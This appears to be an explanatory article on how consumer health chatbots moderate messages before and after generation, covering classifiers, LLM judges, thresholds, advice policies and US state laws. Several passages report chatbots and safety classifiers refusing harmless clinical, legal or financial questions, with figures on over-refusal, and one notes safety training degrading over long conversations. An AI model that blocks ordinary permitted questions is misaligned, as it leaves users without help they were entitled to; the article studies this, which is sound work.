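# Moderation before and after generation in consumer health chatbots: refusing unsafe advice and responding to crisis

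## The checks around a health chatbot and what each can see

A health chatbot is a program that answers questions about health in ordinary language. In most recent products, a large language model writes the answers, with safety checks around it. Some checks read the user's message before the model answers. Others read the model's answer before the user sees it, or while it appears on the screen. Builders add these checks because a wrong answer about a medicine can injure someone, and because some users are at risk of suicide or self-harm.

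A language model is trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. It answers a question one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from those it rates as probable. Earlier health chatbots worked from scripts, so their designers could read everything the program might show. Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, trace the new safety problem to the loss of that ability, because nobody can fully anticipate a model's answers at the design stage, however carefully they curate the content.

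### General assistants and chatbots built for health

People use general assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude for health because they are already at hand. Other companies build chatbots for health alone. Ash offers mental health support. Woebot, which its maker shut down in June 2025, led users through exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy. Tessa was meant to prevent eating disorders, but its operator withdrew it in 2023 over dieting advice.

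Most people who use chatbots for health information use general-purpose ones. Rock Health's *The tortoise and the hare of care*, based on a December 2025 survey of US adults, reports that nearly three-quarters of these users had used ChatGPT, compared with 5% for chatbots from healthcare providers and 4% for those from insurers. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health-related questions. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* gives the January 2026 figure as 230 million. The count is OpenAI's own and includes questions about exercise routines and preparing for appointments as well as symptoms.

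Surveys give a better idea of what people want to know. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. Of these adults, 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, 25% used them to work out the cause of symptoms, and 15% used them to help decide whether to see a doctor. Use fell with age, from 44% of adults under 30 to 17% of those 65 and over. In a poll for the health policy organization KFF, described by SSRS, a similar 32% had turned to AI for health information or advice, 29% about physical health and 16% about mental health.

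The two kinds of product are becoming harder to tell apart. Since July 2026, US users have been able to connect their medical records to ChatGPT, which can then draw on them in any conversation. OpenAI had first tried a separate health area, but found that people with access to it had more than 70% of their health conversations outside it. Safety checks that ran only inside that area would have missed most of these conversations.

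### The four controls

Training is the deepest control because it changes the model itself. Anthropic describes using reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and is rewarded for appropriate ones. Recorded human preferences and the company's own account of how Claude should behave determine which answers count as appropriate. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with support.

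The system prompt consists of written instructions that the builder places before every conversation. Anthropic's *System Prompts* publishes the instructions for Claude's website and apps, which the company sometimes revises. In a small product, the instructions can be narrow. *A Multilingual AI-Driven Conversational System for Cervical Cancer Awareness and Risk Assessment* describes a chatbot whose prompt tells the model to answer only from supplied passages, to decline unrelated questions and to say that it is no substitute for a doctor. Training and the system prompt share a weakness because both work through the model, and nothing outside the model checks whether it has complied.

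The input check and the output check are separate from the model that writes the answer. An input check tests the user's message before the model answers (pre-generation moderation), and an output check tests the draft answer before or while the user sees it (post-generation moderation). Either can be a simple list of forbidden words. More often it is a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories or gives it a risk score and acts when the score passes a set threshold. Either can also be an LLM judge, a language model instructed to decide whether a text breaks a written policy. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* describes an LLM judge in the British government's chatbot that compares the draft answer with numbered rules and returns the numbers of any it breaks.

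Few purpose-built products combine all of these checks. Among the 21 mental health chatbots that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed, 12 relied on fine-tuning (extra training on a narrower set of texts) and nine on prompts, while fewer added filters or risk classifiers. The most visible failures, including missed suicidal content, came from products that relied mainly on prompts. This suggests that relying mainly on prompts may be riskier, but the review compared published descriptions of very different studies and included few commercial products.

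### One message from the keyboard to the screen

Suppose someone writes that they forgot this morning's blood pressure tablet and asks whether to take two tonight.

The input check comes first. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) describe one in unusual detail in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, which reports a trial of a generative version of Woebot. A classifier screened every typed message for clear intent to harm oneself or others, or mention of having recently done so. Flagged messages never reached the language model, and the user could choose to view helplines. Another classifier then checked whether the remaining messages were on topic and steered the user back to the exercise if they were not. The tablet question would pass the first check and probably fail the second, since Woebot was not meant to discuss blood pressure.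 A general assistant is not limited to one narrow topic, so it would let the question through.

An input check's builder decides how much of the conversation it covers. Many checks cover only the latest message, so they can't take into account an earlier disclosure of distress that might change the meaning of a routine-looking remark. Others cover more, such as Anthropic's classifier for suicide and self-harm, which scans the active conversation. All input checks run before the chatbot generates an answer, so they can't examine it. An input check can allow the message, refuse it, send back a fixed reply, add a notice or end the exchange.

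After the message passes the input check, the software assembles the text the model will read. *A Prompt Engineering Framework for Large Language Model–Based Mental Health Chatbots* describes the usual method, which joins the user's question, recent dialogue, any retrieved personal information and the system instructions into one text. The cervical cancer chatbot includes the six most recent turns. ChatGPT, with the user's permission, may add a medication list or recent lab results. So the model may have information, such as which tablet the person takes, that is unavailable to an input check that reads only the typed message.

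The model now writes a draft, shaped by its training and the system prompt. The draft might ask which medicine is involved, explain in general terms how to handle a missed dose, and suggest calling a pharmacist. The last of these is a referral, a recommendation to contact a person or service outside the conversation. The draft might instead tell the user to take a specific amount at a specific time, which is individualized advice, a recommendation fitted to one person's case.

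Only the output check can tell these drafts apart, because it runs after the model has written one. *A Beginner's Guide to Applying Large Language Models in Behavioral Interventions* describes a coaching system called RENEW that flags answers containing specific dosage recommendations or diagnoses. Such a check would pass the general draft and flag the specific one. It can then withhold the answer, have the model write another, or add a warning. Some builders use the same program to check both input and output. *Development and Usability Assessment of a Health Education Conversational Agent* describes a system for patients with gastric cancer in which one module checks the question and then the answer, and the system refuses if either fails.

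What a check looks for matters as much as where it is placed. In the Woebot trial, Microsoft Azure's filter screened both the prompt and the answer for hate, sexual violence and self-harm, and further code verified the formatting and searched for banned words. The protection against medical advice was a line in the prompt. A polite, well-formatted answer with the wrong dose could have passed both the filter and the code checks.

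Some checks run alongside this path. *Beyond Simulations* describes how Ash handles crisis content, meaning text that suggests someone may be at serious risk, most often of suicide or self-harm. The conversational model is mainly responsible for responding. Meanwhile, a fast classifier flags possibly relevant messages and a slower language model checks them. If the slower model confirms a risk, the app shows a crisis banner, a fixed notice with helpline details that the conversational model does not write. Claude has a similar arrangement, and Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* tells users that the banner comes from a separate detection system.

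A check can also alert a human reviewer. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* reports a pilot in which 8% of participants set off at least one automated alert. A clinician reviewed every alert, and none met the threshold for a phone call. The study excluded people with suicidal thinking, so it gives little idea of clinicians' workload in a product open to the public.

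None of this happens for the tablet question. The user sees a few sentences about missed doses and no sign that anything but the model was involved.

After the two-week Woebot trial, members of the study team read all 2,207 generated replies and found no medical advice, diagnosis, offensive language or off-topic answer. They found four undesirable replies that broke no rule, including a cheerful remark to a user who had mentioned being hungover. The result is good, but all the study's authors worked for Woebot's maker, only 81 people used the generative version, and the trial excluded anyone who reported suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent. The trial also tested the checks together, so it doesn't show which of them were needed.

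### Why not rely on the trained model

A well-trained model handles most of these messages properly without help, but its training is not equally reliable in every situation. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that parts of its models' safety training may degrade over a long exchange, so that ChatGPT might point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent but, many messages later, give an answer that violates its safeguards. A separate check need not degrade along with the model. Ash's classifier works without access to the conversational model's internal state or answers, which keeps the two from failing in the same way but also means the classifier cannot detect a bad answer.

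Separate checks are also easier to change than trained behavior. A company can change an LLM judge by rewriting a paragraph of its policy, whereas changing trained behavior requires retraining the model and then finding out what else changed. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard for this purpose. The model takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a decision with its reasoning. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) announced a smaller model that also accepts policies in plain language and runs on a single 16-gigabyte graphics processor. However, OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

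Some tests examine one check in isolation. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* ran 7,232 prompts through a range of safety classifiers with no chatbot attached, so the classifiers can be compared on equal terms. The company worked with NVIDIA, whose own classifiers were among those tested. The benchmark scored only user prompts, so its figures do not carry over to output checks. Anthropic similarly isolates the effect of training by running its suicide and self-harm evaluations without the system prompt, to see the model's own tendencies.

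A separate check also leaves a record. When the GOV.UK judge returns the number of a broken rule, the builder can log it, count how often the judge flags each rule and investigate unusual cases. A refusal written by the model itself creates no such entry, so someone has to find it in the conversation.

### Delay, money and mistakes

Every check takes time, though the delay can be small. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds per call in one production system, with 90% of calls finishing within about 61 milliseconds. The check is that fast because it produces a single token. A judge that writes out its reasoning takes longer, and the delays add up when several checks run in a row. Input checks can often run alongside the main model, which hides the delay. The delay from output checks is harder to hide because chatbots normally show an answer as the model produces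 it. If a check must approve the text first, the system has to hold some or all of it back.

Checks also cost money because they run on every message, including the great majority that need no attention. Artificial Analysis calls this cost a tax on every request.

The more serious drawback is that checks can miss a dangerous message, or flag a harmless one and refuse a reasonable question. OpenAI has said that some content its classifiers should have blocked got through, usually because the classifier underestimated how severe the content was.

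Three measures describe these errors. In an invented example, an input check screens 100 messages, and experts have already established that 20 of them are dangerous.

| | Flagged | Left alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly dangerous | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of dangerous cases that the check flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag, here 72 of 80, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are dangerous, here 16 of 24, or 67%. It depends on both the check and how common dangerous messages are.

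Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value all depend on the threshold. Suppose the builder lowers it, and the check now flags 19 of the 20 dangerous messages but also 20 of the 80 harmless ones. Sensitivity rises to 95%, specificity drops to 75%, and positive predictive value falls to 49%, so about half of all alarms are false. Artificial Analysis advises clinical tools to favor sensitivity and accept the extra false alarms, and consumer chat products to do the opposite. A general assistant that people use for health is both a clinical tool and a consumer chat product. How much a false alarm matters depends on what the check does when it fires. Anthropic writes of its crisis banner that it would rather offer support that someone does not need than miss a person who could use it, and a user can dismiss a banner with a tap. But if the same false alarm triggered a refusal, the person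 asking about a missed tablet would get no answer.

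## Medical, legal and financial content: what is refused and why

Safety checks often treat medical, legal and financial advice as one kind of content. According to AI Alliance's *MLCommons AILuminate*, this is because people normally get such advice from a trained and licensed professional. The professional has to learn the facts of a case before recommending anything, and a client who is harmed may be able to sue. A chatbot has no license and often knows only what the user has typed.

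The grouping of medical, legal and financial advice goes back at least to Llama 2, the language model that Meta released in 2023. Ai2's *26 Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models*, a catalog of hazard lists, records that Meta's safety checks for the model covered crime, hateful or harmful activities, and "unqualified advice" on medicine, finance and law.

### The specialized-advice category

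MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, publishes AILuminate, a benchmark that grades chatbots on twelve categories of hazardous content. One category, specialized advice, covers financial, medical, legal and electoral matters. MLCommons counts it as a contextual hazard, meaning the same content can be harmful in one product and acceptable in another. Testers may leave the category out where it does not apply.

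Under AILuminate, a chatbot can give specialized advice and still pass if the answer includes a disclaimer, such as a suggestion to see a professional. Graders check only for advice and a disclaimer, not whether the advice is true. They would therefore pass a wrong dose followed by "check with your doctor" and fail a correct dose without that line. Graders need no medical training to apply this rule, which helps them agree with one another, but a good score is weak evidence that the advice was safe. AILuminate also tests one question and one answer at a time, so it cannot catch advice that becomes personal over several messages.

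Meta built its safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, around the MLCommons list, and other companies can download it and run it on users' messages, the chatbot's answers or both. Its definition of specialized advice is stricter than the MLCommons one. *Llama Guard 4 12B* defines the category as responses that contain "specialized financial, medical, or legal advice" or that present dangerous activities or objects as safe. Elections have a separate category. The definition makes no exception for disclaimers, so an answer that recommends a dose and ends with "ask your pharmacist" could pass the MLCommons benchmark and still trigger the classifier.

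The default definition covers much of what a health chatbot is for. Builders can change it, because the software passes the list of categories to Llama Guard as ordinary text. In *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Meta invites developers to customize the descriptions for their own uses. A builder could, for example, permit general facts about medicines and forbid only doses fitted to one user, but would then have to test whether the classifier follows the new wording as well as the wording Meta trained it on. A general-purpose classifier left unchanged can also block harmless questions. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), Llama Guard 3 1B, a small earlier version, blocked 6.4% of harmless clinical questions.

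Some lists separate the three fields. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (2025) reproduces one with entries for unauthorized practice of law, tailored financial advice and unauthorized medical advice, so a builder could switch off the medical entry and keep the other two. Bloomberg's (2025) list for financial services has a category called "Non-Financial Advice" for other topics that may be regulated, which in a bank's chatbot would include medicine.

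### How legal and financial questions reach a health chatbot

A health problem often brings paperwork and bills. For example, a man recovering from back surgery might ask the chatbot how to appeal his insurer's refusal to pay for physical therapy. His employer wants him back in two weeks, so he might also ask whether he can lose his job for staying on sick leave. He might then get a hospital bill he can't pay. Before a second operation, a nurse might suggest that he write an advance directive, a document that records which treatments he would want if he became unable to speak for himself.

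He would probably see all of these as questions about his operation, and some are hard to answer from one field alone. To write the directive, he needs to know what a ventilator does, which is medical, and whether his state requires witnesses, which is legal. The appeal depends on the wording of his insurance policy and the medical reasons for the therapy. A chatbot that refuses everything outside medicine would explain the therapy but not how to get it paid for.

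Nippon Life sued OpenAI after a former disability claimant used ChatGPT in a legal fight with the insurer. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* reports that Nippon is asking for $10 million in punitive damages, $300,000 in compensation and an order permanently barring OpenAI from practicing law.

### The line between information and advice

Most policies allow a chatbot to explain a subject and become stricter when it tells one person what to do. The clearest definition for medicine comes from Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. They built g-AMIE, an experimental Google system that interviews a patient and leaves the advice to a doctor, who reviews the case afterwards. During the interview, g-AMIE must not give individualized medical advice, which the researchers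 define as either of two things:

- a specific diagnosis, based on an interpretation of the patient's symptoms, history or test results
- a recommendation for management, such as a treatment, medicine, lifestyle change, test or referral, tailored to the patient's needs and goals

The second part includes referrals, so taken literally it would stop a chatbot from telling a user with crushing chest pain to go to an emergency department. g-AMIE can work under this rule because a doctor reads every case and can send the patient the missing advice. Nobody does that for users of a consumer chatbot, so a consumer product that copied the definition would need an exception for urgent referrals.

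The definition covers only medicine, but its test of whether a recommendation is tailored to one person also works for legal and financial advice. The medical pair below comes from a study by Seo and colleagues, described in the next part, and the other two pairs are invented.

| Field | General information | Individualized advice |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | What is metformin? | Can I take metformin during pregnancy? |
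| Legal | How do people appeal when a health insurer refuses a claim? | My insurer sent me this refusal in March. Should I appeal or sue? |
| Financial | What is a hospital payment plan? | I owe a hospital $14,000. Should I pay it from my retirement savings? |

Metformin is a diabetes medicine, and a drug database is enough to answer the first medical question. The answer to the second also depends on the patient, for example on whether she has had gestational diabetes. A chatbot that answers it with yes or no has made a decision about her treatment.

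Anyone with a health plan could use an explanation of how appeals work. But a user whose insurer denied coverage in March needs to know whether the deadline to appeal has passed, which may depend on the type of plan, the state and the date on the denial letter. If the chatbot recommends suing and gets the deadline wrong, the user may lose the right to appeal.

Graders in *WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark for how language models handle requests for information, do not require a disclaimer when an answer explains a general concept, such as what a mortgage is, without applying it to the user's situation. Explaining payment plans is similar. But whether to empty a retirement account to pay a hospital bill depends on the user's situation. Money taken out early may be hard to replace, and the decision depends on the person's age, the tax due on the withdrawal, other debts and whether the hospital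 would reduce the bill if asked.

A chatbot can answer a personal question with general information. It could tell the pregnant user that doctors sometimes prescribe metformin in pregnancy, list the factors they consider, and suggest that she call her own doctor before changing anything. This is why Llama Guard's category applies to responses. A general statement can also work as a personal recommendation, as when a user mentions having kidney disease and the chatbot replies, "People with kidney disease should avoid this drug." Checking the answer alone would miss that connection, so Meta's instructions require the classifier to be given the user's message along with the answer.

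Lawyers have disagreed for decades about what counts as legal advice. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) describes a non-lawyer's 1967 conviction for publishing a best-selling book of estate-planning advice, which was later overturned on free-speech grounds. In 2014 South Carolina's Supreme Court decided that LegalZoom, which prepares legal documents online, was not practicing law when it filled in forms with customers' own answers. The court did not count the forms as legal advice, even though they were personal to each customer. Definitions of legal practice also differ between states, so a builder can't be sure that one nationwide rule matches the law.

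### A list made for clinical chatbots

*Taxonomy of Comprehensive Safety for Clinical Agents* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single category for specialized advice is too coarse for a medical product. It proposes TACOS, which sorts each user message into one of 21 classes. The class determines whether the message is safe to answer and what information the chatbot has to look up first. The table groups the classes by the handling the paper describes.

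| Group | Classes | Handling |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, non-clinical (5) | Attacks on the system; attempts to extract its instructions; requests for someone's private information; crime or toxic content; copyright infringement | Block, log and warn the user about the specific risk |
| Unsafe, clinical (4) | High medical risk; medical crime; self-harm; messages that contain sensitive personal details | Block, log and warn; for medical advice, a disclaimer or a safe refusal |
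| Safe, non-clinical (2) | Gibberish; irrelevant requests | Alert the user or help them rephrase |
| Safe, clinical, no direct request for information (2) | Descriptions of symptoms; distress about illness | Offer guidance or empathy |
| Safe, clinical, seeking information (8) | General questions, and questions that need outside information | Look up what the question requires, then answer |

The last group has eight classes because a question can need any combination of the patient's records, medical references and information about the app, including none. "What vitamins and minerals are found in milk?" needs none of them. A question about the latest treatment for the user's polycystic ovary syndrome needs the records and the references.

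TACOS and g-AMIE set different limits on medical advice. Seo and colleagues class "Can I take inflammatory painkiller?" as a safe question that requires the patient's records, although a useful answer would be individualized advice by g-AMIE's definition. They class a question about raising one's own dose of diabetes medicine as high medical risk. TACOS treats a question as unsafe when answering it without a proper clinical evaluation would be dangerous. This approach suits a chatbot with access to medical records, but it relies on those records being complete and on the system sorting the question correctly.

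Sorting messages is difficult even for people. The classifiers often confused general questions with those that need medical references, and Seo and colleagues report that most of these mistakes were on messages their human annotators had also taken a long time to agree on. Adding classes can also reduce accuracy. When the researchers split toxic messages into nine types, all five small language models they trained became less accurate on non-toxic messages. The best model correctly classified 86% of them with one toxic class and 77% with nine. It caught slightly more toxic messages with nine classes, 98% against 93%, but a medical chatbot would block all nine types anyway.

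Llama Guard's general-purpose list and TACOS leave different gaps:

- Llama Guard has no class for high medical risk as distinct from ordinary medical advice, and none for a user who describes symptoms or needs comfort. Its self-harm category covers responses that enable or encourage self-harm, whereas the TACOS class includes users' own suicidal thoughts.
- TACOS has no class for legal or financial advice. Requests about hospitals that accept the user's insurance count as questions about the app, and a question about the Nasdaq stock index counts as irrelevant. An insurance appeal fits none of the classes well and could easily end up as an irrelevant request. Elections and defamation have no classes of their own either.

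A consumer health product needs parts of both. Evidence for TACOS is also limited so far, since Seo and colleagues tested it only in Korean, did not release their data, and have not yet studied how its errors would affect clinical work.

### What company policies forbid

A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a company's models. It does not directly control what the models write, and a false story spread widely in 2025 because people confused such a policy with limits on the models' answers.

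OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), effective October 29, barred customers from using the company's services to give themselves or others "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was suitably involved. The Post Millennial's *ChatGPT can no longer give health legal advice* took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop giving such advice. Fact Crescendo's *ChatGPT Did Not Stop Giving Health or Legal Advice* (2025) found the same claim on Facebook and Instagram and rated it false. OpenAI said that the model's behavior had not changed, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* reports that earlier policies had contained similar warnings. Bloomberg Government reported in November that ChatGPT would still draft a contract for anyone who asked.

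The rule may have mattered more for liability than for safety. Lawyers who spoke to Bloomberg Government saw it as an attempt to shift responsibility to the user, and one of them, Oliver Roberts, doubted it would be enough in court. Another, Anthony Davis, said that a malpractice claim generally needs some kind of agreement to give advice, and that a company that disclaims one is harder to sue.

OpenAI's revised *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, prohibits "building or offering" AI tools that give others personalized advice for which a license is needed, again unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The words "building or offering" and "others" make it much clearer that the rule concerns people who supply tools, such as a startup selling a prescription adviser built on OpenAI's models, rather than users who ask ChatGPT about their own prescriptions.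 The new version also forbids customers from stating or implying that the AI holds professional credentials, and requires human review before software automates high-stakes actions in fields such as medicine, law and insurance.

Anthropic's usage policy, as revised in September 2025, similarly focuses on businesses that serve consumers. It classes health care, law, insurance and finance as high-risk uses. A business that uses Claude to advise consumers in these fields must have a qualified professional review the advice first, and must disclose the use of AI. The health care rule does not cover general wellness advice, such as advice on sleep or exercise.

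Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy of December 2024 bars misleading claims of expertise in areas such as health, law and finance. It also bars automated decisions made without human supervision that seriously affect people's rights. Google's 2025 terms for developers who build on its Gemini models were stricter about medicine, and prohibited using them for clinical practice or medical advice.

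Under these policies, a startup that builds a product to give individualized advice through one of these models may have to involve a professional, while the model's maker can let its own general assistant answer a similar question directly.

### What the law forbids

American states have mostly extended existing licensing rules to chatbots instead of writing new rules about the content of answers. California's AB 489, in effect since January 1, 2026, bars companies that develop or deploy AI systems from using titles, letters or phrases, in advertising or in the product, that suggest a licensed health professional is providing the care or advice. The boards that license those professions can enforce it. A chatbot that introduces itself as "Dr. Lee" would violate the law, but the law does not stop a chatbot from explaining a blood test or suggesting a treatment as long as it does not pose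 as a professional.

Illinois went further for mental health. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act took effect in August 2025 and prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own or communicate therapeutically with clients. Violators can be fined up to $10,000 per violation. Self-help materials are exempt if they do not claim to offer therapy, so whether the law covers a chatbot depends largely on how the company describes it and what it does in conversation.

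Nevada's AB 406, in effect since July 2025, bars companies that provide AI systems from claiming that a system can deliver professional mental or behavioral health care. It also bars them from offering a system specifically programmed to do what would count as such care if a person did it. The maximum penalty is $15,000. The law also restricts how therapists and public schools use AI. Because the second ban covers only systems "specifically programmed" to provide care, it restricts therapy apps more than general assistants, even if users bring the same problems to both.

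A New York bill, S7263, which a Senate committee advanced in early 2026, covers more professions. It would make a chatbot's owner liable for substantive advice that would amount to unlicensed practice if a person gave it, in fields that include medicine, psychology and law. Telling users they are talking to a machine would not remove the liability. Under such a rule, the disclaimer that satisfies AILuminate's graders would give a company little protection, and refusing would become the legally safer choice.

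### Whether to refuse

The first argument for refusal is that chatbots lack the accountability of licensed professionals. A lawyer who gives reckless advice can be sued for malpractice, and one who breaks ethical rules can lose the right to practice. Bloomberg Government's article on the Nippon suit notes that AI chatbots have so far faced neither constraint. Vedadi and colleagues similarly argue that in medicine, a licensed professional must remain responsible for decisions that affect a patient's safety.

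A chatbot also cannot examine anyone. In one of the high-risk questions in TACOS, a user with an extreme fever and stomach pain asks whether it is COPD, a chronic lung disease. A doctor would listen to the lungs, press on the abdomen and probably order tests. The chatbot has only the user's description and the user's own unlikely guess at the cause.

But after a refusal, the user with the fever still has to choose between waiting and going to a hospital, and someone who owes $14,000 still has to answer the hospital's letter. Many people have no other adviser. A person disputing a $600 medical bill, for example, may struggle to find a lawyer who charges less than the bill. Roberts expects OpenAI's rule to hurt people who go to court without a lawyer, because in practice they will keep using ChatGPT for legal advice.

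Licensing is a much stronger argument against a chatbot that poses as a doctor than against one that explains what a doctor has said. It also does little to justify refusing a whole subject, since books and public websites have long explained medicine and law without a license. A better reason for caution is that the chatbot has not examined the user's case, because this matters most for answers where a fact it lacks could reverse the recommendation and following the wrong one would do serious or lasting harm. Advice to stop a heart medicine or cash in a pension meets both conditions, but a suggestion to ask a hospital for an itemized bill does not, even though it may be tailored to the user.

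*WildSEEK* comes closer to this approach than a blanket ban does. Its graders expect a prominent, specific disclaimer where an answer takes the place of professional judgment, and no disclaimer where none is needed. For users who may be vulnerable, they mark down content that gives numerical targets for weight or calories, or that presents high-risk financial activity in a way that could harm someone who can't afford the loss. An output check based on the rule against numerical targets could have stopped the kind of dieting advice that led to Tessa's withdrawal, whereas a disclaimer would have left that advice on the screen.

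A chatbot working this way would explain to the man with the back injury why the insurer refused physical therapy, list the records he should request and help him draft the appeal. It would tell him to confirm the deadline with the insurer that day, and to speak to a lawyer or a free legal clinic before signing a settlement.

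## Checking the user's message before the model answers

A rule about medical advice or crisis content is useful only if software can recognize the messages it applies to. Developers use three methods to recognize them, which are, from least to most expensive, word and pattern lists, trained classifiers and LLM judges.

### Word and pattern lists

The input check that takes the least computing power compares a message with a list of forbidden words or with patterns of characters, such as a number followed by "mg". It is fast because it needs no model. *ECHO* (Külçe, Esen and colleagues, 2026) reports that its assistant for people with chronic illnesses runs three such checks in under a millisecond. A developer can also see exactly which rule a message matched.

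A keyword list is a weak check because danger depends more on a message's meaning than on its words. A check that blocks every message containing "overdose" would refuse to help a parent asking about a toddler's overdose of cough syrup. A user can also describe something dangerous without using any listed word. In *Preventing Another Tessa* (Reddy and Reddy, 2025), a keyword filter on a simulated eating disorder chatbot caught only 26 of 50 unsafe prompts.

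Adding more words to a safety filter may not help much. *Self-Reported Health Outcomes in Metabolic Health YouTube Comments* describes pattern rules for finding commenters' statements about their own health. In one check the rules missed 27 statements, 23 of them because of how the commenter had built the sentence rather than a gap in the vocabulary. The rules also falsely matched comments about relatives and acquaintances. A safety filter is meant to detect danger instead, but it has the same difficulties, since people often ask a chatbot about a mother's tablets or a friend's low mood.

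### Trained classifiers

Many classifiers first convert the message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so two messages can count as similar even if they share few words.

OpenAI offers developers a free moderation classifier that returns a score from 0 to 1 for each of 13 categories. Three categories cover self-harm, but none covers medical advice, so a health chatbot that relied on this classifier alone would have no check aimed at dosage questions. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block.

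Classifiers are slower than lists, but users would hardly notice the delay. In *Reflex-Guard* (2026), computing the embedding took 35 milliseconds and a simple classifier added about three more. The complete check averaged 53 milliseconds, though the slowest 1% of requests took about a third of a second or longer. In *RealGuard* (2026), language models with one to eight billion parameters took 29 to 68 milliseconds per input to classify text directly.

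A classifier can also route each message to the part of a system that should answer it. *A Locally Executable AI System for Improving Preoperative Patient Communication* (Sato, Nagata and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for patients awaiting a tooth extraction or a gastroscopy. It compares each message with thousands of questions that clinicians have collected. If the closest match is similar enough, the patient gets the clinicians' answer word for word. Otherwise, the system treats the message as small talk and a small language model replies. For example, the system treats "I am nervous" as small talk but "Are there any ways to ease my nerves?" as a clinical question.

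The best version sorted 393 of 400 test messages correctly, and GPT-4o sorted 394 correctly when the researchers used it as a judge. A prepared answer took about 0.1 seconds and a generated one 8.5 seconds. However, language models wrote the test messages in standard Japanese and specialists then corrected them, so they were tidier than the messages real patients write. Another weakness is that clinical questions unlike any on file go to the language model, the part of the system the researchers trust least to answer them.

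OpenAI points out that a traditional classifier isn't given the written policy and has to infer it from examples that people have labeled safe or unsafe. It is therefore least reliable on messages unlike those examples.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge receives the written policy along with the message, so it can apply distinctions that are hard to capture in a word list, such as between a parent asking about an accidental overdose and someone planning an overdose. It can also work without labeled examples.

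Checking the message first takes extra time and computing power. In Reddy and Reddy's experiment, a judge placed before the model raised the response time by a fifth and doubled the amount of text processed. OpenAI says safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of all the computing power used in some recent launches.

Builders can reduce this cost by running a cheaper check first. One way is to let that check settle the obvious violations and send everything else to the judge. *InvisibleBench* (2025), which tests chatbots for family caregivers, grades answers this way. Its pattern matching finds 60–70% of violations, and the combination needs about 40% fewer judge calls than sending every answer to the judge. The saving would probably be smaller for users' messages, because few of them are obvious violations.

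In the second, the lightweight check sends the judge only messages that might be relevant. OpenAI does this for self-harm and biology, using small classifiers tuned for high sensitivity. The saving is much larger because most messages never reach the judge. But the judge cannot catch a dangerous message that the first classifier misses, because that message never reaches it either.

Judges also make mistakes. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) gave a judge based on Llama 3.3 70B safety rules for mental health chatbots, including one that requires some replies to include a crisis resource, such as a helpline. The judge flagged 55 of the 65 replies that already had a resource as still needing one. When prompted only to check whether a resource was present, the same model detected one in 54 of those 55, so it could evidently find the resource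 but misapplied the rule. The judge also gave the same verdicts in three separate runs, so testing only for consistency would not have revealed the errors. These errors concerned replies, but a judge of users' messages also has to apply written rules. The judge did produce fewer false crisis alarms than the researchers' rule-based system, 28.4% against 48.1%.

### Two thresholds instead of one

With a single threshold, a message that scores just below it gets an answer and one that scores just above it gets a refusal, even though the classifier can barely tell them apart. Reddy and Reddy describe a rule with two thresholds, t_lo and a higher one, t_hi. For a risk score p between 0 and 1, the check should:

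- block the message if p is at or above t_hi
- allow it if p is at or below t_lo
- ask the user to clarify, or send the message for review, if p is in between

Suppose a warehouse worker writes, "My new blood pressure tablets make me dizzy. Can I take half, and can my boss fire me if I won't drive the forklift?" A classifier scores the dosage question 0.70 and the employment question 0.25. The builder gives the whole message the score of its riskiest part, so p is 0.70, and has set t_lo at 0.30.

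| t_hi | Dosage question alone (0.70) | Employment question alone (0.25) | Whole message (0.70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Ask or review | Allow | Ask or review |
| 0.80 | Ask or review | Allow | Ask or review |
| 0.60 | Block | Allow | Block |

With t_hi at 0.80, the chatbot might ask whether the worker has fainted, or whether a doctor has suggested a lower dose. If the builder lowers t_hi to 0.60, the chatbot refuses to answer instead. It also refuses the employment question, which would have passed by itself. A system that scored the two questions separately could explain the general rules on refusing unsafe work and decline only the question about the dose.

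Raising t_hi from 0.80 to 0.90 makes no difference to this worker, but someone whose message scored 0.85 would get a question instead of a refusal. Changing t_hi only moves messages between refusal and a question, so the builder has to raise t_lo to let more messages straight through.

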